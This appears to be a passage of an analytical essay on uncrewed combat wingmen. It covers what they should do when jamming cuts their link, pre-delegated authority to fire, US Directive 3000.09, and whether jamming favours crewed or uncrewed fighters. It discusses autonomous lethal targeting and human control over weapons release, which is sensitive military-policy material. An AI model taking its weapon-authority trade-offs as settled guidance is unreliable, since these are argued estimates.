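Operators in a command centre, however, can give wingmen more attention than a pilot can. Three operators with nothing else to do could direct 15 wingmen if each could handle five, while the busy pilot in the table could direct two. A radar aircraft such as the E-7A offers a compromise, because it carries several operators and can reach distant aircraft by direct radio. But it has to stay well back from enemy fighters, and from 200 km away its signal would reach the wingman 400 times weaker than one from an equally powerful transmitter on a fighter 10 km away.

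The most practical arrangement is probably for a command centre and a pilot to take turns controlling the wingmen. The centre could launch them and guide them towards the fight, a pilot could take over when quick decisions are needed, and the centre could bring the surviving aircraft home. Trevithick and Altman report that the US services want to be able to pass control of their CCAs back and forth in this way. This would free the pilot from supervising a long transit and the centre from managing a fight through a poor link.

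Handing over control creates a new way for a team to fail. If the centre sends two wingmen elsewhere and jamming blocks the message to the pilot, the pilot may fly into a fight relying on missiles carried by wingmen that have already left. If the pilot and the centre both believe they are in charge, the wingmen may receive contradictory orders. More confirmations reduce the risk but can't remove it, because whoever sends the last message can't know whether it arrived, which computer scientists call the two generals problem. So the team has to agree before take-off whose orders a wingman follows if a handover isn't confirmed.

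## What should an uncrewed fighter do when its link is cut?

A wingman needs a rule for what to do when no orders reach it. An uncrewed aircraft is said to have lost link when it can no longer exchange messages with its human controller. Many large drones then fly home, as the Americans had programmed the RQ-170 to do. That suits a surveillance aircraft in quiet airspace. But in a battle, an enemy with a jammer can trigger the routine at will, so any fixed response gives the enemy some control over the aircraft.

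### How long must the silence last?

The wingman has to decide that the link is lost before it can follow any rule. Suppose the pilot's fighter sends a short signal every second, and jamming blocks half of the signals at random. The average wait until n signals in a row fail to arrive is

2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 seconds

If a wingman expects a signal from the pilot every second and only half get through, a rule that declares the link lost after five misses in a row will trigger a false alarm about once a minute. Waiting for ten misses reduces that to about once every 34 minutes, but the wingman then needs ten seconds to recognize a real loss, which is a long time in a fight between jets.

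Emission control makes a lost link harder to interpret, because the pilot may be silent on purpose. The team can agree on silent periods beforehand so that the wingman doesn't start its lost-link routine too early. The wingman can also measure noise in the radio band. Strong noise suggests jamming, while a quiet band suggests that the pilot is silent, out of range or shot down.

### Five rules and their weaknesses

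| Rule | What it preserves | How an enemy could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | The aircraft, and human control over every shot | Jam every link, so that a jammer alone clears the sky |
| Hold at an agreed place | The aircraft, and the chance to resume later | Jam until fuel runs low, or attack the wingman where it circles |
| Continue the last approved task | The human's decision and the attack already under way | Jam just after the approval, then lead the wingman into a trap |
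| Defend itself | The aircraft, without starting new attacks | Fake threats until it has used up its decoys and fuel |
| Engage new targets within limits set beforehand | The mission, even if the link never returns | Offer it decoys, or draw it towards aircraft it may misidentify |

Returning home is the easiest rule to exploit. If four wingmen carry two missiles each, an enemy that jams their links takes eight missiles out of the fight without firing a shot. The jamming doesn't have to be continuous. A wingman that flies towards home for one minute at 250 m/s has to fly 15 km back once the link recovers, so each minute of jamming keeps it out of position for two minutes.

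Holding works better if the wingman moves to where it can receive the pilot's signal again. Suppose it is 20 km from both the pilot and the jammer. If it falls back to a point 10 km from the pilot and 30 km from the jammer, the jamming-to-signal ratio drops by a factor of nine, or about 9.5 dB. That may be enough to restore the link, and the move takes only 40 seconds. Moving towards the pilot is therefore a sensible first step when no attack is under way.

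### An approved bomber that turns

Suppose a wingman and an enemy bomber are 60 km apart, each flying towards the other at 250 m/s. The pilot approves an attack, and the wingman is set to fire at 30 km, a minute later. Five seconds after the approval, a jammer blocks the link. Fifteen seconds after that, with the aircraft 50 km apart, the bomber turns.

The bomber may be going home, dodging or heading for another base. Or the pilot may have mistaken an airliner following a bend in its route for a bomber. Other aircraft may tell the pilot which it is, but with the link cut, the pilot can't tell the wingman.

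If the wingman must return home after ten seconds without contact, it has already left by the time the bomber turns. This prevents it from shooting down an airliner, but also from stopping a bomber heading for another base, and that bomber covers 75 km in the next five minutes. The holding rule has the same result at first, but the wingman can rejoin the fight if the link recovers soon enough.

If the wingman continues its last approved task, the outcome depends heavily on where the bomber goes. If the bomber turns directly away at the same speed, the gap stays at 50 km and the wingman never gets close enough to fire. A ten-minute chase would take the wingman 150 km further, perhaps over the enemy's missile batteries. A limit on the area where the wingman may fly would prevent this.

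More dangerously, the wingman could lose the bomber and pick up something else. Fighter radars pick out aircraft by their speed towards or away from the radar, so a target flying across the beam can disappear from the radar. After ten seconds, the bomber could be anywhere within 2.5 km of where the radar last detected it, an area of about 20 km². After a minute, the radius is 15 km and the area is about 700 km². If the radar then finds an airliner inside that circle, the software may treat it as the target the pilot approved.

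The approval should therefore lapse if the wingman loses track of the target for more than a few seconds. It shouldn't lapse just because the target turns, or any bomber could escape by jamming the link and turning once.

A wingman that may only defend itself drops the attack, and the other aircraft's turn matters only if it looks threatening. If the turn points that aircraft's nose at the wingman, the software may classify it as the start of an attack. Turning away or releasing decoys does little harm if the software is wrong, but firing could kill everyone aboard if the aircraft is an airliner. A self-defence rule needs to distinguish these evasive responses from firing, and shooting at an incoming missile from shooting at the aircraft that launched it.

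If the wingman has authority to engage new targets, the pilot's approval doesn't have to remain valid after the turn. The wingman can identify the bomber again and attack it, or attack an escort if escorts are on its target list. The enemy gains least from jamming under this rule, but the rule relies on the software's perception, and published flight tests provide little evidence that this perception is reliable.

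In this scenario, the best compromise is probably for the wingman to finish the approved attack if it has tracked the target without a break, the target is still inside an agreed area and no more than a minute or two has passed. Otherwise it should move back towards the pilot, defending itself on the way. Under this rule, a human has still chosen the target, and the enemy has only a short time to exploit that choice.

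### Authority given before take-off

Pre-delegated authority is permission, given in advance, to attack without asking again as long as certain conditions hold. For a wingman guarding an air base, a commander might set these:

- Area: the target is inside a box 80 km by 50 km over the sea.
- Time: the permission ends after 15 minutes.
- Target type: heavy bombers only, confirmed by at least two kinds of sensor.
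- Number of weapons: two missiles at most.

The wingman may fire only if all four conditions are met. Even if the software identifies targets very poorly, the limit on missiles caps the number of mistaken shots, so ten wingmen with two shots each can make at most 20.

The choice of area can matter more than the quality of the software. Suppose the software recognises 95 per cent of bombers and mistakes 1 per cent of other aircraft for bombers. In an area with one bomber and 100 other aircraft, it will on average label 0.95 bombers correctly and one other aircraft wrongly, so just over half of its bomber labels will be wrong. If the commander chooses an area with one bomber and only four other aircraft, that share falls to about 4 per cent.

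A short time limit helps because the commander's knowledge goes out of date. If an airliner strays into the box once an hour on average, the chance of at least one doing so is about 22 per cent within 15 minutes and about 8 per cent within five.

An enemy who learns the limits set on an uncrewed fighter can exploit them by flying around the area where it may attack, waiting until its permission to attack expires, or sending cheap drones that look like bombers to use up the two missiles it may fire. Commanders would have to keep the limits secret and change them often.

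Air forces must also decide what an uncrewed wingman should do when messages stop arriving. It can be allowed to fire only while it keeps receiving permission, in which case jamming stops it from firing. It can also be allowed to fire until it receives an order to stop, but jamming could block that order and leave it free to fire. The second design is riskier, but a stop order can be far harder to jam than an ordinary message if the sender transmits it very slowly. At 10 bits per second, a 64-bit coded order would take 6.4 seconds, too slow for the last moments of an attack but fast enough to announce a ceasefire. Any air force that gives its wingmen advance authority to fire should have a slow, jam-resistant channel for stop orders.

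### Can a team work without talking?

Wingmen that lose contact with their pilot may also lose contact with each other, a problem DARPA has worked on for years. Aviation Week's *DARPA Software Lets Manned/Unmanned Teams Fight Despite Jamming* describes it for crewed-uncrewed teams, which may stop communicating because of jamming or to avoid detection.

In 2018 DARPA tested software that its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme had developed for groups of drones. At Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, a human commander supervised the drones at first. When communications degraded or failed, the drones kept to the commander's plan without live direction. DARPA also reported that they responded to unexpected threats and divided tasks among themselves using few messages. These results are encouraging, but they come from DARPA's account of its own test, and the drones were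 much slower than a fighter.

Aircraft can cooperate without communicating if they all run the same calculation on the same data. Suppose wingman A is 40 km from target 1 and 50 km from target 2, while wingman B is 45 km from target 1 and 60 km from target 2. Each aircraft's program calculates which pairing has the shortest total distance. Sending A to target 2 and B to target 1 gives 95 km, against 100 km for the alternative, so both programs select the first pairing.

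The method fails if their data differ. If B has a newer sighting that puts target 2 only 54 km away, B calculates 94 km for the alternative and heads for target 2. A still has the old figure and also heads for target 2, so neither attacks target 1. A team therefore still needs an occasional short message to correct differences in its data.

A 2026 test by L3Harris and Shield AI used such sharing to avoid danger. According to Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, Green Wolf drones carrying electronic-warfare equipment detected unknown radio emissions, classified them and shared the data over a network. Shield AI's Hivemind software then marked out a safe zone and rerouted later drones. No operator had to analyse the signals or draw the new route.

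The test is evidence that software can react to an invisible threat, but it covered navigation, not the choice of targets. The later drones also needed data from the earlier ones. If a jammer blocks the network between them, the later ones have only an old map. An enemy could also scatter cheap transmitters that imitate dangerous radars, to close off a safe route or steer the drones towards real missiles.

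No test of a CCA under jamming appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Air Force may well have run such tests in secret, and Emerald Flag could provide the first open results. For now, the case that a CCA can cope with a lost link relies on tests of other aircraft and on demonstrations with working links.

### What the US directive requires

The current version of Directive 3000.09 dates from January 2023. A memorandum dated 5 June 2026, according to CSIS, ordered an update within 90 days, so the deadline was 3 September. Just Security described the update as still pending in July, and no new text appears to have been released since.

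The Department of Defense requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A wingman with no link can't get more input, so it may continue its attack within those limits but has to break off if the turning bomber leads it outside them.

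The Department of Defense's 2012 version was more explicit about lost communications. If communications degraded or failed, it barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft from attacking targets that "have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". The 2023 version has no such clause.

Removing the 2012 clause changed less than it might seem, because the clause was only a condition for avoiding a special senior review. A weapon that didn't meet it could still go through that review. The 2023 version's definitions have a similar effect, since a weapon that chooses new targets after losing its link counts as autonomous and needs the review. Still, the old clause made designers address lost links explicitly, and the update would be clearer if it restored a similar clause.

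| What the wingman does after losing its link | Senior review under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Returns, holds, evades or releases decoys | Not needed for this behaviour |
| Finishes an attack on a target the pilot selected | Not needed |
| Jams an enemy radar | Not needed, since the force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Shoots down a missile aimed at it | Not needed under an operator's supervision, but unclear without a link |
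| Chooses and attacks new aircraft | Needed |

The entry on missile defence is unclear because the exemption covers "operator-supervised" weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. A weapon designed for supervision may meet that description even though nobody can supervise it through a jammed link. If a wingman can choose its own targets in even one mode, the whole weapon needs the review, even if that mode is meant to be used rarely.

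Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. They check its limits on time and area, the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, and whether realistic tests include enemy countermeasures. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the expected enemy countermeasures can require another review. An overnight software update of the kind Shield AI expects might therefore be big enough to need a review before it is installed.

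The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Jamming that stopped wingmen from fighting during a war would be an obvious case. The 2012 version of the directive did not let a waiver remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that limit, although another part of the directive still requires legal reviews.

The directive doesn't treat holding fire as automatically safe. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but adds that minimising failure does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". An air force that always sent its wingmen home when their links were cut would be following a stricter rule than the directive requires.

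Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive never explains what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is or who determines it. The criticism is fair, and the gap matters more when links are lost. A commander could claim to have exercised judgment by confining a wingman to a small area for five minutes, or by releasing it over half an ocean for the night. Both orders could comply with the directive's wording, although the second leaves far more to the software.

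Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told reporters that "the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," according to Breaking Defense. He added that it does not cover science and technology work, and the article listed the CCA among programmes then at the experimental stage. Production contracts were signed in June 2026, so that exclusion no longer applies to the first CCAs.

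CSIS wants the update to cover software as well as aircraft and missiles. Any program that can select and engage targets would count as an autonomous weapon, even if it only directs other machines. This would close a loophole. If a program on one aircraft picks targets and orders four wingmen to attack them, each wingman is only following an order, even though no human chose the targets.

### Who releases a CCA's weapons?

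US officials have said that people will control the use of force by CCAs, but they have not said exactly what happens when the link fails. Borger gives the most specific account, in which operators confirm that a target is hostile and authorise the weapon. Frank Kendall said after his X-62A flight in 2024 that there would always be human oversight when such aircraft used weapons.

Kendall had also told The New York Times in 2023 that requiring individual human decisions could be the difference between losing and winning, and that opponents would probably not accept the same restriction. His two statements are consistent only if "oversight" can mean approving a mission and its limits rather than every shot.

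Defense.info's *An Update on Collaborative Combat Aircraft* (2026) similarly reports that the Air Force describes CCAs working as wingmen, alone or in swarms without continuous human supervision, while operators set "mission objectives and engagement parameters". Those parameters could easily become authority delegated in advance. But the flights it describes were much more modest, with planned routes and push-button take-offs and landings.

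For now, a pilot probably has to approve each target, though the Air Force seems to be leaving itself room to change this. Under current practice, an uncrewed wingman that lost its link could finish an approved attack but not start a new one.

The organisation that oversees such weapons may also change. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for uncrewed forces to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. The memo, dated 30 November, sets deadlines for choosing a commander, creating careers in robotics and consulting Congress about the command's powers. The mission statement stresses building affordable uncrewed forces quickly. That gives the command a reason to want wingmen that stay useful under jamming, so it matters who will have the authority to refuse them.

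### Must drones for a major war fight without control?

Justin Bronk, a RUSI analyst, argues that drones built for war between major powers must be able to engage targets without real-time human control. A major power can jam datalinks over a wide area, and drones are most valuable where jamming is heaviest. A drone that needs permission for every shot may therefore be useless where an air force would most like to avoid sending a pilot.

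How far the argument applies depends on the target. A drone can attack a bridge or a runway without new permission because commanders can choose the target before take-off, as they have long done with cruise missiles. Radars are an intermediate case. Israel's Harpy, a drone in service since the 1990s, searches an area for radar signals and dives on their source without human approval. A radar's transmissions identify it, though its crew can switch it off or set up a decoy.

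Bronk's argument is strongest for mobile targets that appear during the mission, such as missile launchers and fighters, because nobody can specify them individually before take-off. But these are also the targets software is most likely to misidentify, and their situation changes fastest.

The main legal objection to letting the drone attack without a link is that the law of war requires those who carry out an attack to cancel it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A pilot can do this until the missile leaves the aircraft, and sometimes afterwards. When nobody can reach the drone, only its software can detect that a supposed bomber is an airliner. A commander can reduce the danger by choosing a place and time at which airliners are very unlikely, but has to make that judgement before the facts are known.

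If a commander sets reasonable limits and the software still shoots down an airliner, it may also be hard to show that any one person acted unlawfully. Horowitz argues that the person who sent the aircraft remains accountable. That works well for a reckless order, but less well for a careful order followed by an error nobody foresaw.

There are practical objections too. Nobody can tell an isolated wingman that friendly fighters have entered its area or that a ceasefire has begun, and an enemy can study how it chooses targets. The premise that jamming will cut off control is also a little too absolute, since short-range links and brief orders are hard to jam. Bronk is probably right that some drones in a major war will have to fight without real-time control, but this doesn't justify giving every CCA permission to choose its own targets.

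### Where the UN talks stand

No treaty specifically governs autonomous weapons. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a few determined governments can block a result. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that international forums still had no agreed definition of these weapons, and that various organisations were calling for regulation or a ban. At their November meeting, states agreed only on basic elements of a definition and two more years of work, without negotiations on binding rules.

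The limits under discussion closely resemble those a commander sets for a wingman. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed restricting the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. It also wants people to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and switch it off in time. An uncrewed wingman that has lost its link could still meet the first set of restrictions, because its limits are stored on board. It would fail the supervision requirement as soon as jamming blocked the order to stop, unless negotiators accepted an automatic expiry after a few minutes as enough.

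## Does jamming favour keeping the pilot or replacing the pilot?

Jamming gives aircraft designers reasons both to keep the pilot and to replace the pilot. In a 2025 article republished by Asia Times, Arun Dawson, a doctoral researcher at King's College London, wrote that potential enemies' heavy investment in jamming may push designs either towards a pilot in the cockpit or towards an aircraft that can keep fighting when it is cut off. Dawson doesn't say which is better. That depends on how often the link works and how much an uncrewed aircraft can do without it.

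### How much of the time must the link work?

Suppose an uncrewed force is worth C while its human commanders can reach it and D while they can't. If the link works for a share p of the time, the force is worth on average

pC + (1 − p)D

Suppose a crewed force of the same cost is worth B. The uncrewed force is at least as good if

p ≥ (B − D) / (C − D)

The table uses illustrative values of 0.9 for C and 0.75 for B, so the uncrewed force is better as long as its link never fails.

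| Value of the uncrewed force when cut off (D) | Share of the time its link must work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83 per cent |
| 0.3 | 75 per cent |
| 0.5 | 63 per cent |
| 0.7 | 25 per cent |
| 0.75 or more | None |

An aircraft that flies home whenever it loses its link belongs in the top row. In September 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, gave the closest thing to an official statement on what a CCA would do if it lost its link. Browne and colleagues quote him as saying that it would return to base by default, "which takes them out of the fight".

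Better software helps only a little at first. Raising D, the uncrewed aircraft's value without a link, from 0 to 0.3 cuts the required link time by 8 percentage points, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts it by about 38. If jamming leaves the link working only 10 per cent of the time, D has to reach 0.73, almost the value of the crewed force. An aircraft that is excellent with a link and poor without one is then the worst choice, so heavy jamming favours either keeping the pilot or building an aircraft that fights well without a link.

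The share p must also be measured over the fighting rather than the whole flight. Suppose a two-hour flight includes ten minutes of fighting, and the enemy jams the link for five of them. The link works for 96 per cent of the flight but only half of the fight. With D at 0.3, the uncrewed force is worth 0.6 in that fight, well below the crewed one. With D at 0.7 it is worth 0.8, and the enemy also has less reason to jam, because cutting the link lowers the force's value by only 0.2 instead of 0.6.

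Jamming hurts crewed aircraft too, because their pilots lose the information other aircraft send them. If the crewed force is worth 0.8 with its links and 0.5 without them, an uncrewed force with a D of 0.3 needs its link 67 per cent of the time to match it. A comparison that assumes jamming has no effect on the pilot is therefore biased against the uncrewed force.

No public test has measured C or D for a CCA, and both will vary with the mission. A drone sent to photograph an airfield can keep taking pictures without a link, so its D may be close to its C. A drone sent to find and shoot enemy fighters has a much lower D if it must ask permission for every new target. Browne and colleagues complain that the Air Force began with air combat, the harder job. In 2023, Pentagon leaders made it the immediate priority for CCAs and left reconnaissance and transport for later, although large reconnaissance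 drones already did much of their work automatically. On jamming, the complaint is fair, because a cautious air force would first remove people from the missions that suffer least when the link fails.

### Why replace the pilot at all?

Most arguments for replacing pilots, such as cost, have little to do with jamming. Dawson cites a 2011 study which found that a surveillance drone cost roughly half as much over its lifetime as a comparable crewed aircraft. If the same saving applied to combat jets, the same money would buy twice as many uncrewed jets as crewed ones. If that also doubled the force's value, C would rise to 1.8 and D from 0.3 to 0.6, and the uncrewed force would need its link only 12.5 per cent of the time.

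A saving that large would matter more than any likely improvement in datalinks, but there are reasons to doubt the saving. A surveillance drone doesn't need a fighter's speed, sensors or missiles. Doubling the number of aircraft may not double their value, especially when jamming cuts them off. Browne and colleagues point out that adding sensors to a battle doesn't help each aircraft understand it, just as adding cameras doesn't necessarily make a better self-driving car. Running costs are also uncertain. In October 2026 Lieutenant General Linda Hurry, who heads Air Force Materiel Command, said the Air Force was "just starting" to plan how it would maintain its CCAs, according to The Vanguard USA's *Air Force just starting CCA drone sustainment planning*.

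Speed of production may be a better argument. FlightGlobal (2026) describes CCAs as a way around the high price and slow production of traditional fighters, which keep Western air forces small. Air Force officials have long said they need to buy 72 fighters a year, but the fiscal 2027 request covers 62, according to Military Times' *US Air Force outlines the fighter fleet it needs by 2035* (2026). Uncrewed jets could make up some of the difference if their builders avoid the same shortages of engines and missiles.

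Dawson notes that NATO air forces are also short of trained pilots. Training a pilot takes years, while an air force can copy a program to a new aircraft in minutes. This is a good argument for a fully autonomous aircraft. It is a weaker argument for a wingman, which still needs a pilot to command it, and weaker still for a remotely piloted jet, which needs its own crew.

The war with Iran in 2026 showed how far a government may go to avoid losing pilots. In August, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* podcast that the United States had fired 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the first couple of months and had nearly run out of two other long-range missiles. It still had plenty of bombs, he said, but some of them can glide only 50 to 100 miles, within reach of Iranian air defences, and nobody wanted to risk pilots in an unpopular war.

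If Clark's account is right, avoiding risk to pilots uses up scarce missiles, and an aircraft that a government is willing to lose would give it more options. But cheap long-range missiles would too, and Clark thinks these are what the United States needs. An uncrewed jet is worth having as well only if it can do something a missile can't, such as search for a moving target, carry a sensor or return to fly again.

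Removing the pilot also removes the seat, the oxygen supply and the limits of the human body. Dawson reports estimates that pilots reduce an aircraft's ability to manoeuvre, accelerate and hold high speeds by as much as 80 per cent, but adds that this figure may be disputed. At 250 m/s, a jet that could pull 15 g would turn at about 34 degrees per second, compared with 20 at 9 g. The faster turn would be a big advantage in a dogfight, but the jet would need a stronger and heavier structure. It would help less against missiles, many of which can turn at 30 g or more, and would hardly help in identifying an aircraft 100 km away.

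Simulated dogfights may understate this advantage. In *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, a Navy pilot points out that the human in the AlphaDogfight Trials felt no g-forces, which would have made the contest harder for him but not for the AI.

### Who expects the pilot to disappear?

In April 2025 Rear Admiral Michael Donnelly, who directed the US Navy's air warfare division, said the Navy's next fighter, the F/A-XX, may be its last with a pilot, according to Military Times' *F/A-XX could be the Navy’s last piloted fighter, bring greater range*. Even if he is right, the Navy could still have fighter pilots in the 2060s, because it expects the F/A-XX to start replacing its current jets in the 2030s and fighters often serve for 30 years or more.

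Elon Musk, then an adviser to President Trump, dismissed crewed aircraft as obsolete, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Navy Secretary Nominee Touts Service’s NGAD, with Improved Range and Capacity*. *The Future is Unmanned* (Phillips-Levine, Phillips-Levine and Mills, 2021) argued that a new crewed fighter for the Navy would be obsolete when it arrived in the mid-2030s, partly because AI had beaten people at chess, Go, the video game StarCraft II, poker and in the simulated dogfights of 2020.

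Past surprises in AI are a good reason to distrust any claim that a task is permanently beyond it. An air force commander whom Dawson quotes said "robotified warfare" was centuries away, which is far too confident. But victories in games are weak evidence that AI can handle jamming and deception. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board. Poker players can't see each other's cards, but they know which cards are in the deck, whereas a pilot may meet an aircraft or a jammer that nobody on their side has seen before.

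Forecasts of the last fighter pilot also have a poor record. Dawson finds premature ones going back to 1957. In 2015 Ray Mabus, then Secretary of the Navy, said the F-35 "almost certainly will be" the last crewed strike fighter his department would buy, but in 2026 the Navy ordered another. Military Times' *US Navy selects Boeing to build next-generation F/A-XX fighter* (2026) reports that the development contract, announced in September, is worth $20 billion.

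Dawson describes several ways to replace the pilot, and jamming affects them very differently. An air force could build its fleet around stealthier versions of today's remotely piloted drones. That would keep people in charge of weapons, but these aircraft would be the most vulnerable to jamming, because their D is close to zero in a fight. It could instead put AI in charge of F-16s like those the Air Force's Project Venom is modifying for tests. Dawson thinks this could produce a squadron as capable as one with pilots, but that assumes the software can do the whole job, and no published test has come close to showing this. With large swarms of cheap drones, an air force could accept a lower D for each aircraft if enough got through.

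### What does a pilot on board add?

A pilot on board can still make decisions when every link has failed. That matters most if the enemy is also trying to deceive the aircraft, because jamming removes the outside reports that could expose a decoy. Dawson notes that people have confused computer vision simply by putting tyres on an aircraft.

Tests without deception may therefore overstate D. If software scores 0.7 against an opponent that hides nothing but 0.4 against one that uses decoys, the link has to work 70 per cent of the time, instead of 25 per cent, for the uncrewed force to match a crewed one. Decoys also fool pilots. If they lower the crewed force's score from 0.75 to 0.65, the link has to work only 50 per cent of the time. The case for the pilot therefore depends on deception hurting people less than software. Browne and colleagues give plausible reasons to think it does, chiefly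 that pilots can recognise their own confusion, but nobody has published a direct comparison in air combat.

Dahm (2025), a senior fellow at the Mitchell Institute, makes a similar claim more strongly in *Disconnected by Design*. He writes that, with current technology, only crewed aircraft of the latest generations can work without a network, solve complex problems and follow a general order against an enemy that adapts. He thinks autonomous aircraft would need significant advances in general AI to do the same. That requirement is probably too strict for a narrow task such as guarding a fixed area, where the software only has to recognise a few kinds of aircraft. It is more convincing for a flight deep into enemy airspace with an order such as "stop missiles reaching the fleet", since the pilot may have to choose targets that nobody foresaw.

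Moscioni, who trained to fly the EA-18G Growler, a jamming aircraft, argues for keeping pilots without relying on jamming. He notes that officials predicted the end of fighter pilots after drones succeeded in Iraq and Afghanistan, yet the Air Force chose in March 2025 to put a pilot in its next fighter, the F-47. Photographs of two new Chinese combat aircraft, the J-36 and J-50, also appear to show cockpits. He concludes that people still belong in the cockpit for tactical, ethical and cultural reasons, and wants the United States to encourage crewed aircraft until the end of the century.

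Moscioni is right that air forces with access to secret tests are still paying for cockpits, which is some indirect evidence that their software can't yet replace a pilot. But air forces choose a fighter's layout many years before it enters service, and the officers who choose it are often pilots. China and the United States may also be copying each other. None of this supports a recommendation for the next 75 years. His cultural reasons are the weakest, because a tradition of flying fighters doesn't help anyone win a battle or avoid shooting down an airliner.

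Making the crew optional could delay the choice between keeping and replacing the pilot. Moscioni reports that the builder of the B-21 bomber says it can fly with or without a crew. Such an aircraft could carry a crew when commanders expect heavy jamming and deception, and fly without one on a simple but very dangerous mission. But it carries the weight of a cockpit on every flight, and it is too expensive to treat as expendable.

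### A pilot close enough to talk to

The mixed force is meant to raise p instead of D. Keeping the human near the uncrewed aircraft shortens the link, which makes it much harder to jam. Suppose that, in the model, a distant commander can reach the wingmen 40 per cent of the time and a pilot flying nearby can reach them 80 per cent of the time. With D at 0.3 and the same software, the wingmen are worth 0.54 under the distant commander and 0.78 under the pilot.

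Dahm's article builds a whole way of fighting on this idea. He argues that China has prepared for decades to cut the long-distance links that American forces depend on, and then to strike the scattered units that remain. He would have the US Air Force assume from the start that those links will fail:

1. A distant headquarters broadcasts objectives, lists of targets and intelligence.
2. Stealthy fighters receive the broadcast but don't reply, so the enemy has no transmission to locate.
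3. Their pilots combine it with what their own sensors detect, and decide what to do.
4. They direct older fighters and CCAs nearby over very weak directional radio links or lasers.

Many small groups would attack at once in this way, instead of one large formation that has to coordinate by radio. The Mitchell Institute's *Disconnected by Design* (2025), a summary of the policy paper behind the article, calls these groups "locally networked formations". Each group still depends on short-range links between its members.

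The proposal is a sensible response to jamming because it depends little on the most vulnerable links. But headquarters wouldn't know who had received its broadcast, and two groups might attack the same target or leave another target alone. The groups would also rely on air bases within range of enemy missiles, which Dahm acknowledges they would need to defend.

Dahm cites real operations as evidence. American F-22s directed other aircraft over Syria as early as 2015, and Israeli F-35s flew ahead of strikes on Iran in 2024 and 2025 to map its radars and missile sites, which helped guide Israeli F-15s and missiles. These cases support the idea that a stealthy fighter can act as a forward command post, but they are much weaker evidence about commanding CCAs, because trained pilots flew the other jets and could fill the gaps in an order.

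The Mitchell Institute is also part of the Air & Space Forces Association, which promotes the interests of the US Air Force, and Dahm's recommendations include buying more F-35s, B-21s and F-47s. This is a reason to look closely at objections from inside the service, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### Does tying drones to a fighter defeat the purpose?

Browne and colleagues describe the Air Force's move towards control by nearby pilots as a retreat. In early 2023, senior leaders said CCAs had to operate "untethered with a high level of autonomy" because of electronic warfare. By late 2024, they wanted tight control through line-of-sight links. In the model's terms, the service went from relying on a high D to relying on a high p within about 18 months. Browne and colleagues ask how many of the studies behind its future fleet still assumed that the drones could work alone.

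They make two further objections to tying the drones to a fighter, or "tethering" them. The first is the load on the pilot. If the software perceives the battle poorly or behaves unpredictably, the pilot has to divert attention to supervising it just when flying and fighting are most demanding. This can make the pilot's own aircraft less effective, which the simple model leaves out. If the crewed jet is worth 0.75 by itself but only 0.6 while its pilot supervises two wingmen, the wingmen have to add more than 0.15 before the team is better than the pilot alone.

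The other objection is that the enemy has good reason to concentrate on the command aircraft, because shooting it down also removes its wingmen from the fight, or at least their human direction. Suppose the nearby pilot can reach the wingmen 80 per cent of the time, but the enemy destroys the pilot's jet at the start of one fight in five and nobody takes over. The wingmen then have a human commander only 64 per cent of the time, and their value falls from 0.78 to 0.68. That is below the crewed force's 0.75, even without counting the lost pilot.

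Both objections are serious, but better equipment and training could weaken them. The US services plan to make it possible for a second fighter to take control of the wingmen, which would restore much of their value if the handover got through the jamming. Pilots could also give wingmen simpler jobs that require fewer orders. Browne and colleagues themselves want the Air Force to invest in better datalinks, better cockpit interfaces and several ways of controlling drones at short and long range, as well as in crewed fighters and new weapons. These investments would also improve a mixed force, so their disagreement with supporters of a mixed force is partly about when to buy large numbers of CCAs.

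An uncrewed wingman tethered by a short-range link can still carry more missiles, take risks that a pilot shouldn't and fly itself when the link briefly fails. The claim that tethering contradicts the purpose of autonomy therefore goes too far. It holds only if the air force bought the wingman to fight alone.

### War games for and against the wingman

Bryan Clark, a former submarine officer who runs war games for the US Navy and its allies, reaches a harsher conclusion than Browne and colleagues, mostly for reasons unrelated to jamming. He told ChinaTalk about a recent game at the Naval War College in which senior Navy leaders tried out a new mix of forces. He said the game showed that crewed-uncrewed teaming "doesn't work" except in a few narrow cases.

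His main reason is that uncrewed systems are useful partly because commanders can accept losing them, but an attack on one may also kill people nearby. A crewed aircraft or ship may end up defending the machine that was meant to protect it. Uncrewed systems may also be slower or have less range, so crews have to slow down or wait for them to refuel. And when both sides' machines are firing in the same space, either side can easily misidentify a friendly aircraft and shoot it down.

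Clark stresses that a cheap wingman is easier to detect than the stealthy fighter beside it. The range at which a radar detects an aircraft grows with the fourth root of the aircraft's echo strength. If a wingman's echo is 100 times as strong as an F-35's, a radar that detects the F-35 at 40 km detects the wingman at about 126 km. If the wingman stays 10 km from the F-35, an enemy that detects the wingman therefore knows roughly where to look for the F-35.

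This creates a problem for Dahm's plan, because the wingman should stay close to its pilot to protect the link but far away to protect the pilot's stealth. Moving it from 10 km to 100 km away makes the signal between them 100 times weaker. Making the wingman as stealthy as the fighter would solve the problem, but Clark warns that it would then also need very good passive sensors, a long range and a runway. The result would be close to an F-35 without a pilot and would cost nearly as much.

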